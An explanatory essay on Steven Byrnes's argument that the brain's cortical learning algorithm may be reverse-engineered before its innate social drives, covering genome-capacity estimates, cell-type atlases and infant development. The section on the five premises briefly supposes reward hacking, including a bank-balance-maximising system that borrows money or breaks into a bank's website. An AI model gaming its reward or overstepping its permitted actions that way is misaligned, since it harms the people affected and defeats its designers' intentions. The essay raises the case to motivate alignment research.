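# Reverse-engineering cortical learning before understanding the brain's innate drives

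## The worry and the terms it is stated in

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that uses the same main principles of learning and motivation as the human brain, whether its builders copy those principles from neuroscience or reinvent them. A small group of researchers worries about the order in which scientists will discover these principles. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, described the worry in a comment on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that if neuroscientists reverse-engineer the learning algorithm of the cortex before they learn anything new about the hypothalamus and brainstem, the result will be "a recipe for making an AGI with radically alien motivations", and nobody will yet know how to make one with humanlike empathy or altruism.

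Byrnes wrote the comment in reply to Jacob Cannell under *Framing approaches to alignment and the hard problem of AI*, a post about a set of conversations from late 2021 on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their designers intend. Cannell runs a startup and has blogged about brains and AI on and off since 2010. He wanted more reverse-engineering of the brain because it might inspire artificial empathy and might also let people copy human minds onto computers sooner. Byrnes shared the hope for empathy but thought it depended on which part of the brain people understood first. Cannell agreed. He added that the cortex seems to get 90 percent or more of the attention in neuroscience, though neither man offered a count, and that the smaller and older structures beneath it probably hold more of the innate complexity that matters for learning.

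### Two subsystems

The cortex is the folded sheet that forms the brain's outer surface, and perception, language and planning depend on it. The striatum, deep inside each hemisphere, receives input from most of the cortex and helps select actions based on past reward. The hypothalamus, about the size of an almond, sits at the base of the brain. It regulates hunger, body temperature and hormones, and takes part in mating and defence. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and regulates heartbeat and breathing. Its upper end contains cells that release dopamine, a chemical signal involved in learning from reward.

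Byrnes groups these structures by whether they learn from scratch. His learning subsystem consists of the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum, which make up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume. He holds that it starts with random outputs, which might at most make an infant twitch, and gradually learns useful ones from experience. The steering subsystem is chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genome specifies its circuits, which run innate reactions and send rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem. A squirrel's cortex and a human's can therefore run much the same algorithm, but the squirrel learns to bury nuts because its steering subsystem rewards different things.

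Each subsystem has its own senses. When a dark blob expands in the upper part of a mouse's view, which often means a diving bird, the superior colliculus, a visual area of the brainstem, triggers an escape. The visual cortex could not do this from birth. It may learn to represent expanding blobs, but which of its neurons will do so is not fixed in advance, so the genome cannot wire those neurons to the legs. For the same reason, the steering subsystem has no ready access to learned concepts such as debt or popularity, which makes social motives puzzling on this account.

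Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems by learning rather than by evolutionary age, though he admits a resemblance to the "triune brain". In that theory, which Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan spread in the 1960s and 1970s, evolution added a limbic system on top of a reptilian core, then a neocortex on top of both. The theory gets the history wrong, since the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers half a billion years ago. It also groups the parts wrongly. MacLean put the basal ganglia, which include the striatum, with the brainstem, and the hypothalamus with the hippocampus and amygdala, whereas Byrnes places the striatum with the cortex and the hypothalamus with the brainstem. He thinks both of his subsystems go back at least to the first vertebrates, and probably further, since fruit flies have a centre whose learning resembles the cortex's.

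In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 15. Conclusion*, Byrnes (2022, revised January 2026) tells readers to throw out his whole series if its neuroscience is nonsense, and says he knows of no careful analysis that has checked it. An essayist in the magazine Asterisk finds support for the theory in several lines of research but calls it far from validated in its details. The essayist proposed in 2016 that the brain contains many specific training signals of evolutionary origin, and so is a sympathetic judge.

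### How the brain learns, and what it rewards

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from reward and punishment. Take a rat in a box with two levers. The left lever delivers cheese, which counts as a reward of +1, and the right lever delivers a shock, which counts as −1. The rat begins with an estimate of 0 for each lever. After every press it moves its estimate for that lever halfway towards what it received:

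new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (reward − old estimate)

One press on the left brings that estimate to 0.5, and a second brings it to 0.75. One press on the right brings the right lever's estimate to −0.5. A rat that favours the lever with the higher estimate will soon stop pressing the right lever. The quantity in brackets is the reward prediction error. Some dopamine neurons fire in a pattern that closely parallels it, which is one reason to think brains do something similar. The brain's version is surely more elaborate. Byrnes thinks it includes a learned model of the world in which the animal can try out a plan before acting on it.

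The formula contains no cheese. It would work just as well if shocks counted as +1, and the rat would then learn to seek them. Byrnes accordingly splits the study of the brain's reinforcement learning into two questions:

(A) How does the learning algorithm work?

(B) What exactly is the reward function?

The reward function is the rule that assigned +1 to cheese and −1 to shocks. In an animal, it consists of innate drives, which make some things pleasant or unpleasant in themselves. By contrast, wanting to get out of debt is a goal that a person acquires when innate drives act on a learned understanding of money.

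An experimenter can study question A for decades using one thing that rats like and one that they dislike, such as cheese and electric shocks, without finding out what else rats find rewarding. Progress on A therefore brings little progress on B, so A could be answered long before B. Byrnes's impression is that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on A and practically none that address B directly. The word "directly" is important to that claim, because some research does bear on what a mouse finds rewarding, even if it immediately produces a circuit diagram and not a reward function. Asterisk cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on the hypothalamic neurons that make isolated mice seek company, and from David Anderson's at Caltech on a circuit that gates mating.

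On a five-star scale of research priorities, Byrnes gives five stars to reverse-engineering human social instincts and minus five to working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms.

### What a builder could put in the steering subsystem

Someone with a working copy of the cortical algorithm would still have to attach a steering subsystem to it. Byrnes sorts the possible ingredients of that subsystem into three kinds.

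Some ingredients are necessary for intelligence itself. He is unsure which ones, but his candidates are a curiosity drive, an innate attraction to human faces and speech, and signals that help set up the learner's architecture. Curiosity alone might not be enough, since the learner could spend its time studying ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and ignore people and technology. These ingredients may matter only early on. A system that already knows a lot will look for new information even without an innate drive, because it has found such information useful.

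The other human drives include hunger, disgust, awe and the fear of spiders, but the important ones are the social drives behind sympathy, guilt, attachment, status-seeking and the wish for approval. Byrnes does not expect AI systems to have any of these other drives by default. Somebody would have to work out how they function and then persuade developers to build them in.

Finally, a programmer can invent drives that no animal has, such as a reward for every rise in a company's bank balance or for a better solar cell. A drive to do whatever the human supervisor wants would be another, but nobody knows how to write it.

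Jacob Cannell and Byrnes disagree about what the second group contains. *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* includes Cannell's objection that humans have no innate drive for status at all. Cannell thinks infants seek control over whatever strongly affects their surroundings, including their parents' beliefs and moods, and that status-seeking grows out of this general motive. Byrnes strongly believes otherwise, and doubts that an infant could work out which actions will widen its future options. If Cannell is right, question B has a shorter answer than Byrnes thinks, and a builder who supplied only general motives would get status-seeking as a by-product, though this would offer little reassurance without sympathy as well.

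### The argument in five premises

With these terms the worry can take the form of an argument. The premises need quite different kinds of evidence.

1. Researchers can infer how the cortex learns mostly from theory, with little new data. Anatomy and physiology bear on this, because the task is far easier if every area of the cortex runs roughly one algorithm, a hypothesis that goes back to Vernon Mountcastle in the 1970s and bears the name cortical uniformity. It is harder if Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus are right that evolution produced separate modules for language, physical intuition and so on. Engineering bears on it too. Cannell regards the success of deep learning as, in part, a success in reverse-engineering the brain.

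2. Researchers cannot infer the social drives in the same way. What matters here is how many separate circuits there are and how far behaviour alone narrows down the candidates. Byrnes guesses that a full description of the human reward function would run to thousands of lines of pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, and Cannell called that reasonable. Byrnes's own research sits awkwardly with this premise. In 2024 and 2025 he published sketches of how human social drives might work, including two that he names Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and his method is largely to synthesise what others have already found. If the sketches hold up, theory reaches further into the steering subsystem than the premise allows.

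3. A capable system needs scaffolding and hardly any other human drive. Byrnes appeals to high-functioning sociopaths, who understand science and language and carry out elaborate plans although their social drives differ greatly from most people's. He grants that they have some, however, and a drive that looks weak in an adult may have done its work in infancy. Machine learning experiments are a second source of evidence. Adding a curiosity reward is how researchers eventually got a learning program through *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that had defeated earlier ones.

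4. Builders will not wait for the social drives. Neuroscience has no bearing on this one. The evidence is the conduct of AI developers: which reward functions they write now, and whether warnings have ever changed their plans. Byrnes observes that the field of reinforcement learning has always cared more about how to maximise a reward function than about what the function should be.

5. The motives that result will be dangerous. Records of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designer did not intend, count as evidence, and so do theoretical arguments about what a capable planner would do in pursuit of almost any goal. Byrnes expects the bank-balance reward to work well until the system is competent enough to borrow money or break into the bank's website. Jeff Hawkins, who also divides the brain in two, argues that there is no such catastrophic risk, partly because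 a cortex by itself has no goals. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself.

The third premise matters more than it seems to. If a cortical learner never became intelligent without sympathy and the wish for approval, nobody could build the capable system until question B had at least a rough answer. The discoveries would then come in the right order without anyone arranging it, and the first two premises could both be true without any harm resulting.

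### Whether brain-like AGI matters

All of this concerns one kind of machine, which people may never build, or they may build something else first. Byrnes's *A new version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" is out!* (January 2026) announces a revised series and keeps its abstract, which begins by supposing that someone someday makes an AGI on principles similar to the brain's.

Large language models, which acquire most of their knowledge by learning to predict text, are the obvious rival to brain-like AGI. Asterisk contrasts their knowledge, which stays fixed after training, with the continuous learning Byrnes has in mind, and concedes that if language models suffice for general intelligence, his theory of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. Byrnes doubts they will suffice. He expects developers to converge on something brain-like whether or not they read any neuroscience. In the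 January 2026 revision of his series, he still described it as alignment research "not related to LLMs" and estimated that superintelligent brain-like AGI was 5 to 25 years away, though he was unsure of both ends of the range.

Language models have meanwhile taken on a good deal of research themselves. This makes it more likely that very capable AI will be developed in a way that makes the cortical algorithm irrelevant, though it does not refute Byrnes, whose claim is about the limits of such models.

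Question B would still matter to some extent even then. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that learning to predict text is safer than reinforcement learning, and that many of the reasons for optimism about current language models apply less than they used to. Someone has to decide what a reinforcement learning system is rewarded for, and Byrnes thinks this choice is especially important for aligning any general AI that learns from rewards, brain-like or not.

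## Estimating how much of the brain's design goes to learning and how much to drives

The first two premises are that theory can reveal how the cortex learns but not how the social drives work. Both depend on how much innate design the brain contains and how much of it belongs to each subsystem. The genome sets an upper limit on the total, because nearly everything innate is inherited through it.

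### What fits in a genome

DNA is a string of four chemical letters, and it takes 2 bits to pick one letter out of four. The human genome has about 3.2 billion letters, or base pairs, so it can hold

3.2 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6.4 × 10⁹ bits = 0.8 gigabytes

In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives a figure of 3 gigabytes, which is right only if each letter takes up a whole byte, as in a text file.

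Suppose the cortex has 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals. Storing one bit for each, such as whether it is strong or weak, would take 10¹⁴ bits, or about 16,000 times what the genome holds. Identifying each synapse's target among 10 billion cortical neurons would take another 34 bits, since 33 bits can distinguish only 8.6 billion. Listing the targets of all the synapses would therefore take more than 500,000 times what the genome holds.

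The inputs to these estimates are rough. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) compares a genome of 3 × 10⁹ letters with a whole brain of 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections, each needing 37 bits to specify its target. He concludes that the genome is at least six orders of magnitude too small, though his numbers give a slightly smaller factor of about 600,000. Khan and Venkatesan (2024), in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence*, also put 100 trillion synapses in the whole brain, so 10¹⁴ is probably too many for the cortex alone. For the cortex, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate at least 10¹⁵ bits. That is about 160,000 times the genome's capacity, or enough to specify some 30 trillion synapses at 34 bits each.

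*Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2021) gives the lowest count of the brain's synapses, at most 10¹², a hundredth of the usual figure. Storing one bit per synapse would still take about 150 times the genome's capacity. Researchers call this gap the genomic bottleneck. Its size is uncertain by a factor of a few thousand, depending on what one counts, but the genome is too small in every version of the calculation.

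The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify every connection between its neurons. The worm has 302 neurons, and a complete table of which ones connect takes about 90,000 bits. Its genome holds about 200 million bits, roughly two thousand times as many, and the wiring is largely the same from worm to worm.

The human genome's 0.8 gigabytes is a generous upper limit on the information in the brain's innate design. Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, points out in his interview with Patel that much of the genome goes towards making a working cell, and that people share a good deal of this machinery with yeast. Genome length is also a poor guide to how much design an animal needs. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as the human one, but that doesn't suggest its brain is 40 times as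 elaborate.

### Innate skill in a small genome

A genome that cannot list the brain's connections can still hold rules for making them. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. So the genome's limited capacity doesn't show that the brain must learn its detailed wiring from experience. Zador starts from the same numbers and thinks most animal behaviour comes from the genome, with clever learning algorithms explaining rather little of it.

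Zador's evidence is what animals can do before they have had much time to learn. Squirrels jump from tree to tree within months of birth, colts walk within hours, and spiders hunt from the start. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and tunnel complexity, and pups raised by mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. He also compares children with the image-recognition systems of his time. One system trained on more than 10 million questions with answers, and a child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night, for a year to get as many.

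He adds an evolutionary argument. Suppose species X performs at 98 percent of its adult level at birth, while species Y starts at 50 percent and needs a month of learning to reach its adult level. If the adults are equally good, X will displace Y, because more of its young survive the first month and its generations are shorter. Learning is an advantage only when it raises the adult level, which it may do where the environment changes within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal, for example, can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

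This does not refute Byrnes, because most of the examples do not show where in the brain the innate knowledge is. Burrowing could belong to the steering subsystem, and so could the mouse's escape from a looming shape, which both men cite. The cases that Zador places inside the learning subsystem are harder to reconcile with Byrnes's view. Rat pups form a map of space in the hippocampus the first time they explore outside the nest, and people have a patch of cortex that specialises in faces. But Zador says that the content in these cases is learned and only the framework is innate, which is close to what Byrnes thinks. Zador also thinks the cortex may consist of many copies of one basic circuit. The two disagree mainly about how much of behaviour the innate part explains, and the genome calculation has no bearing on that.

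Shuvaev, Zador and their colleagues at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory have since used two artificial neural networks to test whether a small genome could store a ready-made skill. The larger network performs a task, such as recognising handwritten digits, and the smaller one stands in for the genome. Each neuron in the larger network has a label, which in the handwriting task is a string of ten binary digits. The smaller network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

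To train the pair, the experimenters teach the larger network for a short while on the task. They then teach the smaller network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths, and finally they reset every connection in the larger network to whatever the smaller one outputs. For the digits they went round this loop 500 times. What they want is a small value of

J = E₀(G) + γH(G)

where G is the artificial genome, E₀ is the error that the larger network makes before any training of its own, H is the size of the genome and γ sets how heavily size counts. In practice they fixed the size and reduced the error.

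| Task | Connections and other parameters in the larger network | Compression | Score with no training | Score after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| *BeamRider*, an Atari game | 3.3 million | up to about 3,500-fold | close to trained level | – |
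| *HalfCheetah*, a simulated runner | – | 4.9-fold | close to trained level | – |

Guessing would score 10 percent on either set of images. When the experimenters shuffled the connection strengths that the artificial genome had produced for the digits, the score fell to that level, so the genome had stored information about where the strengths belonged as well as a sensible range of values.

However, the inherited skill was narrow. A network that could read digits from the start learned to recognise clothing more slowly than one that started from random connections. On the photographs, compression improved initial performance but did not speed up later learning. The skill did transfer from the photographs to pictures of house numbers, where the artificial genome helped as much as copying all the connections directly, with 92 times fewer numbers. Shuvaev and colleagues also concede that the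 method is biologically unrealistic, since each generation writes what it has learned back into its genome.

In June 2026, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues applied the idea to networks with memory in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. Their network is a chain of identical modules of 20 to 80 neurons, and it must track the last N digits in a stream of zeros and ones. In the hardest task, it classifies the sum of those digits as odd or even. Every time the network passes 98 percent accuracy, the experimenters add a module and raise N by one. They compared training all the connections from each module to the next directly with having a small network, made of three layers of 16 units, generate them.

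With direct training, the number of connections to learn grows with N and with the square of the module's size, reaching about 240,000 for modules of 80 neurons at N = 40. The generating network hardly has to grow as N rises. Hamidi and colleagues report savings of orders of magnitude but no single compression ratio. The generated wiring was also highly repetitive. The connections between one pair of modules correlated at 0.67 to 0.90 with those between another pair, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 under direct training. This is a hint that a genome with limited capacity favours repeated circuits like those seen in the cortex, although the experimenters had already made the modules themselves identical.

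A small genome can also store a way of learning. Wang and colleagues used a rule in which the change in a connection depends on the activity of the two neurons it joins, weighted by four adjustable numbers. Storing four numbers for every connection would take more space than storing the connections themselves, so they assigned four to each neuron instead. For a layer with 64 neurons on each side, this cuts 16,384 numbers to 512. Networks that started with random connections and used such rules navigated unfamiliar mazes better than a standard memory network did, although they inherited 1,300 numbers and the memory network inherited more than 20,000.

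Engineers have compressed both finished skills and learning rules to fit through a bottleneck, so the genome's limited capacity does not by itself favour Zador's view of the brain or Byrnes's.

### What the genome's size leaves open

The limit of 0.8 gigabytes covers the learning algorithm, the drives, the reflexes and the rest of the body, so we cannot tell from it how much goes to each. It leaves room for an intricate learning algorithm with five crude drives, or a page-long algorithm with ten thousand drives.

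A short program may still be hard to find. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible programs 1,000 bits long, so knowing the length hardly helps anyone find the right one. A critic of Byrnes argued that evolution has probably compressed the contents of the genome, so they will look like noise and be hard to read as an elegant program. The critic also suspected that part of the algorithm comes from the machinery of the cell and the womb. Byrnes replied that the genome specifies that machinery too, so the limit still holds.

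He does not rely much on the limit set by genome size, which he says is not his strongest argument. He prefers to point out that people can learn rocket engineering, although nothing like it existed while their brains were evolving. An algorithm that can learn so unfamiliar a subject can assume little beyond generalities, such as that patterns recur and that things are often made of other things. He does not see how an algorithm like that could be impossibly intricate. But the rocket example supports only the conclusion that the algorithm contains little knowledge about particular subjects, and the way it learns could still be subtle. He puts more weight on cortical uniformity than on this example.

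### Where the different kinds of neuron are

Counts of cell types bear more directly on how the brain's design is divided between learning and drives. A cell type is a group of neurons that differs from others in which genes are active, and often in position and wiring. Neuroscientists used to sort neurons by shape and a few marker proteins, but they can now measure which genes are active in each of millions of cells. In 2023 several teams, including Langlieb and colleagues and Yao and colleagues, used such measurements to publish atlases of the whole mouse brain, which contain thousands of distinct cell populations.

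According to *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a February 2026 preprint by Chen and Macosko, the atlases consistently show the greatest variety of cell types deep in the brain. Within each of the cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum, different areas have largely the same types, with modest local variations. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, most of the small clusters of cells have types of their own. Many researchers had expected the cortex to be the most varied region. Richard Masland, an expert on the retina, estimated in 2004 that it might have as many as 1,000 types.

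Chen and Macosko plot the number of cell types in each region of the mouse brain against its number of neurons, which they take from an earlier resource, the Blue Brain Cell Atlas. They describe the relation as a power law:

number of types = c × (number of neurons)ᵏ

They find that k is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. They give no value for either exponent, so the values used here, k = 0.2 and k = 1.2, are only illustrative. With these values, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types in the learning subsystem and about 16 times as many in the steering subsystem.

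Marblestone says innate circuits need their own cell types because the genome has to connect particular neurons without any learning. The most likely way is for two neurons to carry matching surface proteins that make them form a synapse when they touch, and cells with different proteins are different cell types. A learning network needs much less of this prespecified wiring. He says the code for an artificial network with eight layers is hardly longer than the code for one with three.

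Chen and Macosko give swallowing as an example of what the steering subsystem handles. A circuit in the brainstem activates dozens of head muscles in the right order and adjusts to breathing and to the contents of the mouth and stomach. They compare this to the part of a company's software that deals with tax codes, where programmers have to write out every special case.

One objection is that counting cell types does not measure how complicated a computation is. A computer chip has very few kinds of transistor, but the wiring between them is extremely complicated. Marblestone's argument partly answers this objection, because the genome cannot place each neuron individually the way an engineer can place each transistor. The number of cell types may therefore be a fair proxy for the complexity of innate wiring, but it is a much worse proxy for the difficulty of a learning algorithm. A common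 cortical neuron would count as one type even if it followed an intricate rule for changing its synapses. The low count in the cortex is encouraging for anyone hoping to find a single algorithm there, but it does not mean that the algorithm is simple.

A second difficulty is that the hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, swallowing, vomiting and body temperature, which nobody building an AI needs to copy. Experimenters have linked particular groups of cells in rodents to thirst, air hunger, itch, nausea and the experience of isolation, so some of the variety of cell types does serve drives, but Chen and Macosko do not say how much. They also assign compassion and social bonding to the steering subsystem, but they have no count of the cell types behind either, so the social drives could account for a large part of the variety or very little of it.

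The counts also depend on how different the analyst decides two cells must be to belong to different types. Where cells vary gradually, as they tend to in the cortex, a coarse threshold gives fewer types than a fine one. Most types in the steering subsystem are very rare, so an atlas that samples too few cells will miss some, which would make the true contrast larger than the measured one. The counts also depend on where regions are divided. Combining two cortical areas that share their types adds neurons but no types, while combining two hypothalamic clusters that share none adds both. The slopes therefore partly restate the finding that cortical areas share their types. They come from regions within one species, so they don't show how brains changed as they grew.

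The preprint has not gone through peer review, and it is not independent support for Byrnes's theory, because Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the two subsystems and for helping with the writing. They also thank Marblestone for conversations, so his citing their work in the interview adds no further support. They count the thalamus among the varied regions, yet their written definitions put it in neither subsystem. Still, several teams produced the atlases, and the underlying observation does not depend on a theory about learning. The contrast between cortex and hypothalamus is probably real, and it supports the view that the steering subsystem will take longer to catalogue. Chen and Macosko themselves conclude that researchers cannot count on shared circuit principles there and will have to characterise thousands of cell types exhaustively.

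### How long a description of the drives would be

Byrnes has guessed thousands of lines of pseudocode and, on another occasion, tens of thousands. He offers the larger number as a current guess, not one based on a count of circuits. He notes that it is tiny compared with an AI model's billion learned parameters, but far more complicated than any reward function in a published reinforcement learning paper. He places himself between Cannell, who thinks the circuitry is simple, and Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the opposite extreme. Patel imagines about a thousand lines of Python, one for each reward.

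All of these would fit easily in the genome. At 40 characters a line, Patel's thousand lines come to 40 kilobytes, and the genome could hold 20,000 copies of them. Fifty thousand lines come to 2 megabytes, or 0.25% of the genome. The genome's size severely limits how many of the adult cortex's connections it could store, but it hardly constrains the drives.

The atlases do not settle the length either. If 2,000 cell types in the steering subsystem needed ten lines each, the total would be 20,000 lines, close to Byrnes's larger guess, but ten is arbitrary and many of those types run reflexes. Patel asked Marblestone how many letters of the genome go to each subsystem. Marblestone did not know, but he suggested counting the genes that distinguish the steering subsystem's cell types and direct their wiring, then comparing the space they take up with that of the genes that distinguish visual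 from auditory cortex. This would give a better estimate of the split between the subsystems than the atlas papers' totals, though it would still count genes for reflexes such as swallowing together with genes for drives such as shame.

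## Judging whether cortical learning will be understood first

Researchers may understand cortical learning before the brain's innate drives because guesses about learning are easier to check than guesses about the drives. Atlases of cell types also suggest that the hypothalamus and brainstem will take longer to catalogue than the cortex. This is a weaker reason, since researchers could finish a catalogue of cortical cells and still not know how the cortex learns.

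### How to check a guess

A theorist who proposes a rule for how the cortex changes its synapses can program the rule, feed it images or attach it to a simulated body, and see whether it learns. She can use any reward for this test. If the rule doesn't learn, she can change it and try again. A rule that learns well in many settings must exploit regularities that hold in many settings, and she can reason about those regularities without examining a brain.

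Now suppose she proposes an innate rule about fighting or eating. Byrnes (2022, revised January 2026), in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, cites two circuits that experimenters found in the rodent hypothalamus. One makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it has won. The other raises a rat's appetite for salt after repeated dangerous shortages. Both rules are sensible, but evolution could have settled on others. A simulated mouse would learn a maze about equally well with or without either rule, so she can't infer from its score which rules real mice have and has to examine their brains instead.

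A good score doesn't prove that the cortex uses her learning rule either. Aran Nayebi, who models brains at Carnegie Mellon University, described a stricter test to Middlebrooks (2025), in *Aran Nayebi discusses a NeuroAI update to the Turing test*. He compares the activity of a trained network with recordings from a population of neurons in an animal. The results can be hard to interpret because two brains of the same species respond somewhat differently to the same stimulus, so a mismatch may mean that the model is wrong or only that brains vary. A neuroscientist needs a rule that passes this test, while someone who just wants a capable machine can stop at the first rule that works.

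Adam Marblestone told Patel he suspects that much of the brain's evolved sophistication lies in its cost functions, the measures of error that a learner tries to reduce, which differ across brain areas and stages of development. If he is right, a theorist could find the correct cortical learning rule, test it without the right cost functions, and reject it because it learned badly. Understanding cortical learning would then require understanding part of the brain's innate drives. Marblestone doubts that thinking harder will be enough to find the cortical algorithm, and wants neuroscience to have much better tools.

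### The case for learning from scratch

Byrnes thinks question A is easier than it looks because the cortex learns from scratch. A trained neural network is bewilderingly complicated inside, but the complexity comes from running a fairly short training procedure that an engineer wrote. If an adult cortex is like a trained network, theorists can ignore most of what they find in it and look for the procedure that produced it.

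Byrnes's claim allows for plenty of innate structure, including the rules for changing synapses, the large-scale wiring and the learning rates of different areas. It excludes only useful output before any learning. Byrnes says that even 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex would be consistent with it, though he doesn't believe there are that many. He also says that his view of the problem's difficulty doesn't depend on cortical uniformity. That seems too optimistic, because finding 50,000 algorithms would require far more data than finding one.

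#### Newborns

If the cortex is useless until it has learned something, then anything useful a newborn does without learning must come from elsewhere, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus. Blumberg and Adolph (2023), in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, argue that the cortex has no control over the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. Psychologists infer what babies think from where they look and what they reach for. On this view, many psychologists have attributed to the cortex behavior that lower structures produce.

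In *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023) propose instead that the cortex has a weak influence from the start, which gradually strengthens. A second group of critics asks why cortical and subcortical mechanisms should be correlated if they develop independently for the first four months. Blumberg and Adolph (2023) reply to both groups in *Infant action and cognition*, saying that the dispute also concerns "core knowledge" and whether infants and adults represent things like number and morality in the same way.

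Blumberg and Adolph's evidence is mainly about movement. Even if they are right, a cortex that cannot yet move the eyes could still contain innate knowledge of what eyes see. Nor does a late start show that a part of the body learned its function, since some innate traits, such as beards, develop years after birth. Glanz, Sokoloff and Blumberg (2023), in *Neural decoding reveals specialized kinematic tuning after an abrupt cortical transition*, found that activity in the motor cortex carries more information about limb movements after an abrupt change during development. Scheduled maturation could produce this change as easily as learning could.

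Byrnes is wary of infant experiments. Two respected books report as fact that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, but babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. By three months a baby has been awake for about 4 million seconds, which is a lot of time to learn, and it may have begun learning in the womb.

#### One algorithm or many

Byrnes feels strongly that someone who understood in detail how one area of the cortex works would be well on the way to understanding all the others. One reason is that the cortex varies smoothly, with a fairly continuous series of forms between areas with three layers and areas with six. An engineer can gradually shrink some of a neural network's layers to nothing and have a network that still learns at every stage, but nobody could turn a program that sorts lists into one that solves logic puzzles in small steps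 and have a useful program at each step.

Uniformity in turn supports the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. If the adult cortex runs one algorithm everywhere, learning from different inputs and training signals would explain how its areas come to do jobs as different as hearing and planning. Engineers already use one kind of network, the transformer, to produce text, images, music and commands for robots.

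Critics point out that cortical areas differ in thickness, cell shape and development. Byrnes cites a 2016 study by Glasser and colleagues that distinguishes 180 areas. He replies that these are differences in the settings and wiring of one algorithm, and that even Jeff Hawkins, the best-known enthusiast for uniformity, accepts variations. The reply is reasonable, but it could be used to explain almost any finding. To test uniformity, its supporters would have to say in advance which differences are too large to count as settings. A different kind of rule for changing synapses in one area would be a good candidate.

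Builders may not need all of this variety. Infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, and some people live independently and hold jobs without a cerebellum. Theorists could also copy the wiring and settings of the 180 areas from published neuroscience instead of deriving them.

#### Random wiring

Byrnes's remaining argument is based on granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals. The adult cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half the neurons in the brain. The hippocampus and layer 4, an input layer of many cortical areas, also contain granule cells.

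If 20 signals arrive and each granule cell responds to a particular combination of three, there are 1,140 possible combinations. A large population of these cells can therefore respond to two similar input patterns with activity in quite different sets of cells, which neuroscientists call pattern separation. Later neurons can then learn which granule cells to respond to. This arrangement suits a brain because neurons can easily adjust one layer of synapses in response to errors, but passing errors back through several layers is difficult.

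Byrnes thinks chance determines which granule cell connects to which nearby inputs. If so, the genome cannot specify what any one cell will respond to, and the neurons that receive its signals have to learn. In partial support, he notes that the genome is too small to list connections for 50 billion cells, and that fruit flies with identical genes differ in the wiring of the corresponding cells. He isn't sure whether this holds for vertebrates.

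A commenter on Byrnes's post who knew cortical development well accepted the argument for the cerebellum and the fly, which were outside his field, but not for the cortex. Neighbouring cells in layer 4 tend to respond to similar things, so random wiring among neighbours would scramble very little. The connections from layer 4 to the layers above also follow a pattern. Even in animals that have never seen anything because experimenters sewed their eyelids shut, neurons in the visual cortex respond selectively to lines at particular angles.

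Byrnes asked whether that holds without retinal waves, bursts of spontaneous activity that sweep across the eye before it opens. The commenter answered that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. Mice whose waves are less coordinated fail to track moving stripes. This supports Byrnes's view, since the visual cortex seems to learn from the waves. But the genome sets up the waves, so the body provides both the learning system and the activity it learns from. The argument from random wiring is therefore strong for the cerebellum but rather weak for the cortex, which matters more here.

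### Where learning starts

The same commenter argued that evolution would surely give the cortex a head start if it could. Edges have existed for as long as eyes have, so he saw no reason for every animal to have to learn about them. He added that learning without strong assumptions about the world is computationally intractable.

Byrnes answered that he had trained an image-recognition network from random connections on his laptop. The network's strong assumptions, such as that useful patterns are local and can occur anywhere in an image, were in its architecture. The commenter withdrew the word "intractable" and instead made the more practical claim that, without a head start, there is too much to learn in too little time. He also pointed out that a learning rule could, as its first step, set every connection to its adult value. Under Byrnes's definition, that might count as learning from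 scratch, even though all the knowledge would be innate.

The order of discovery depends less on where the innate assumptions are stored than on how many there are and whether theorists can guess them. Some seem guessable. For example, the Astera Institute, which employs Byrnes, has begun a project based on Doris Tsao's ideas about vision. Marblestone says the project builds in assumptions about how surfaces bound objects and hide one another, so that a system needs less training. A theorist can work out these facts about the physical world by reasoning, but could not work out a mouse's salt appetite that way.

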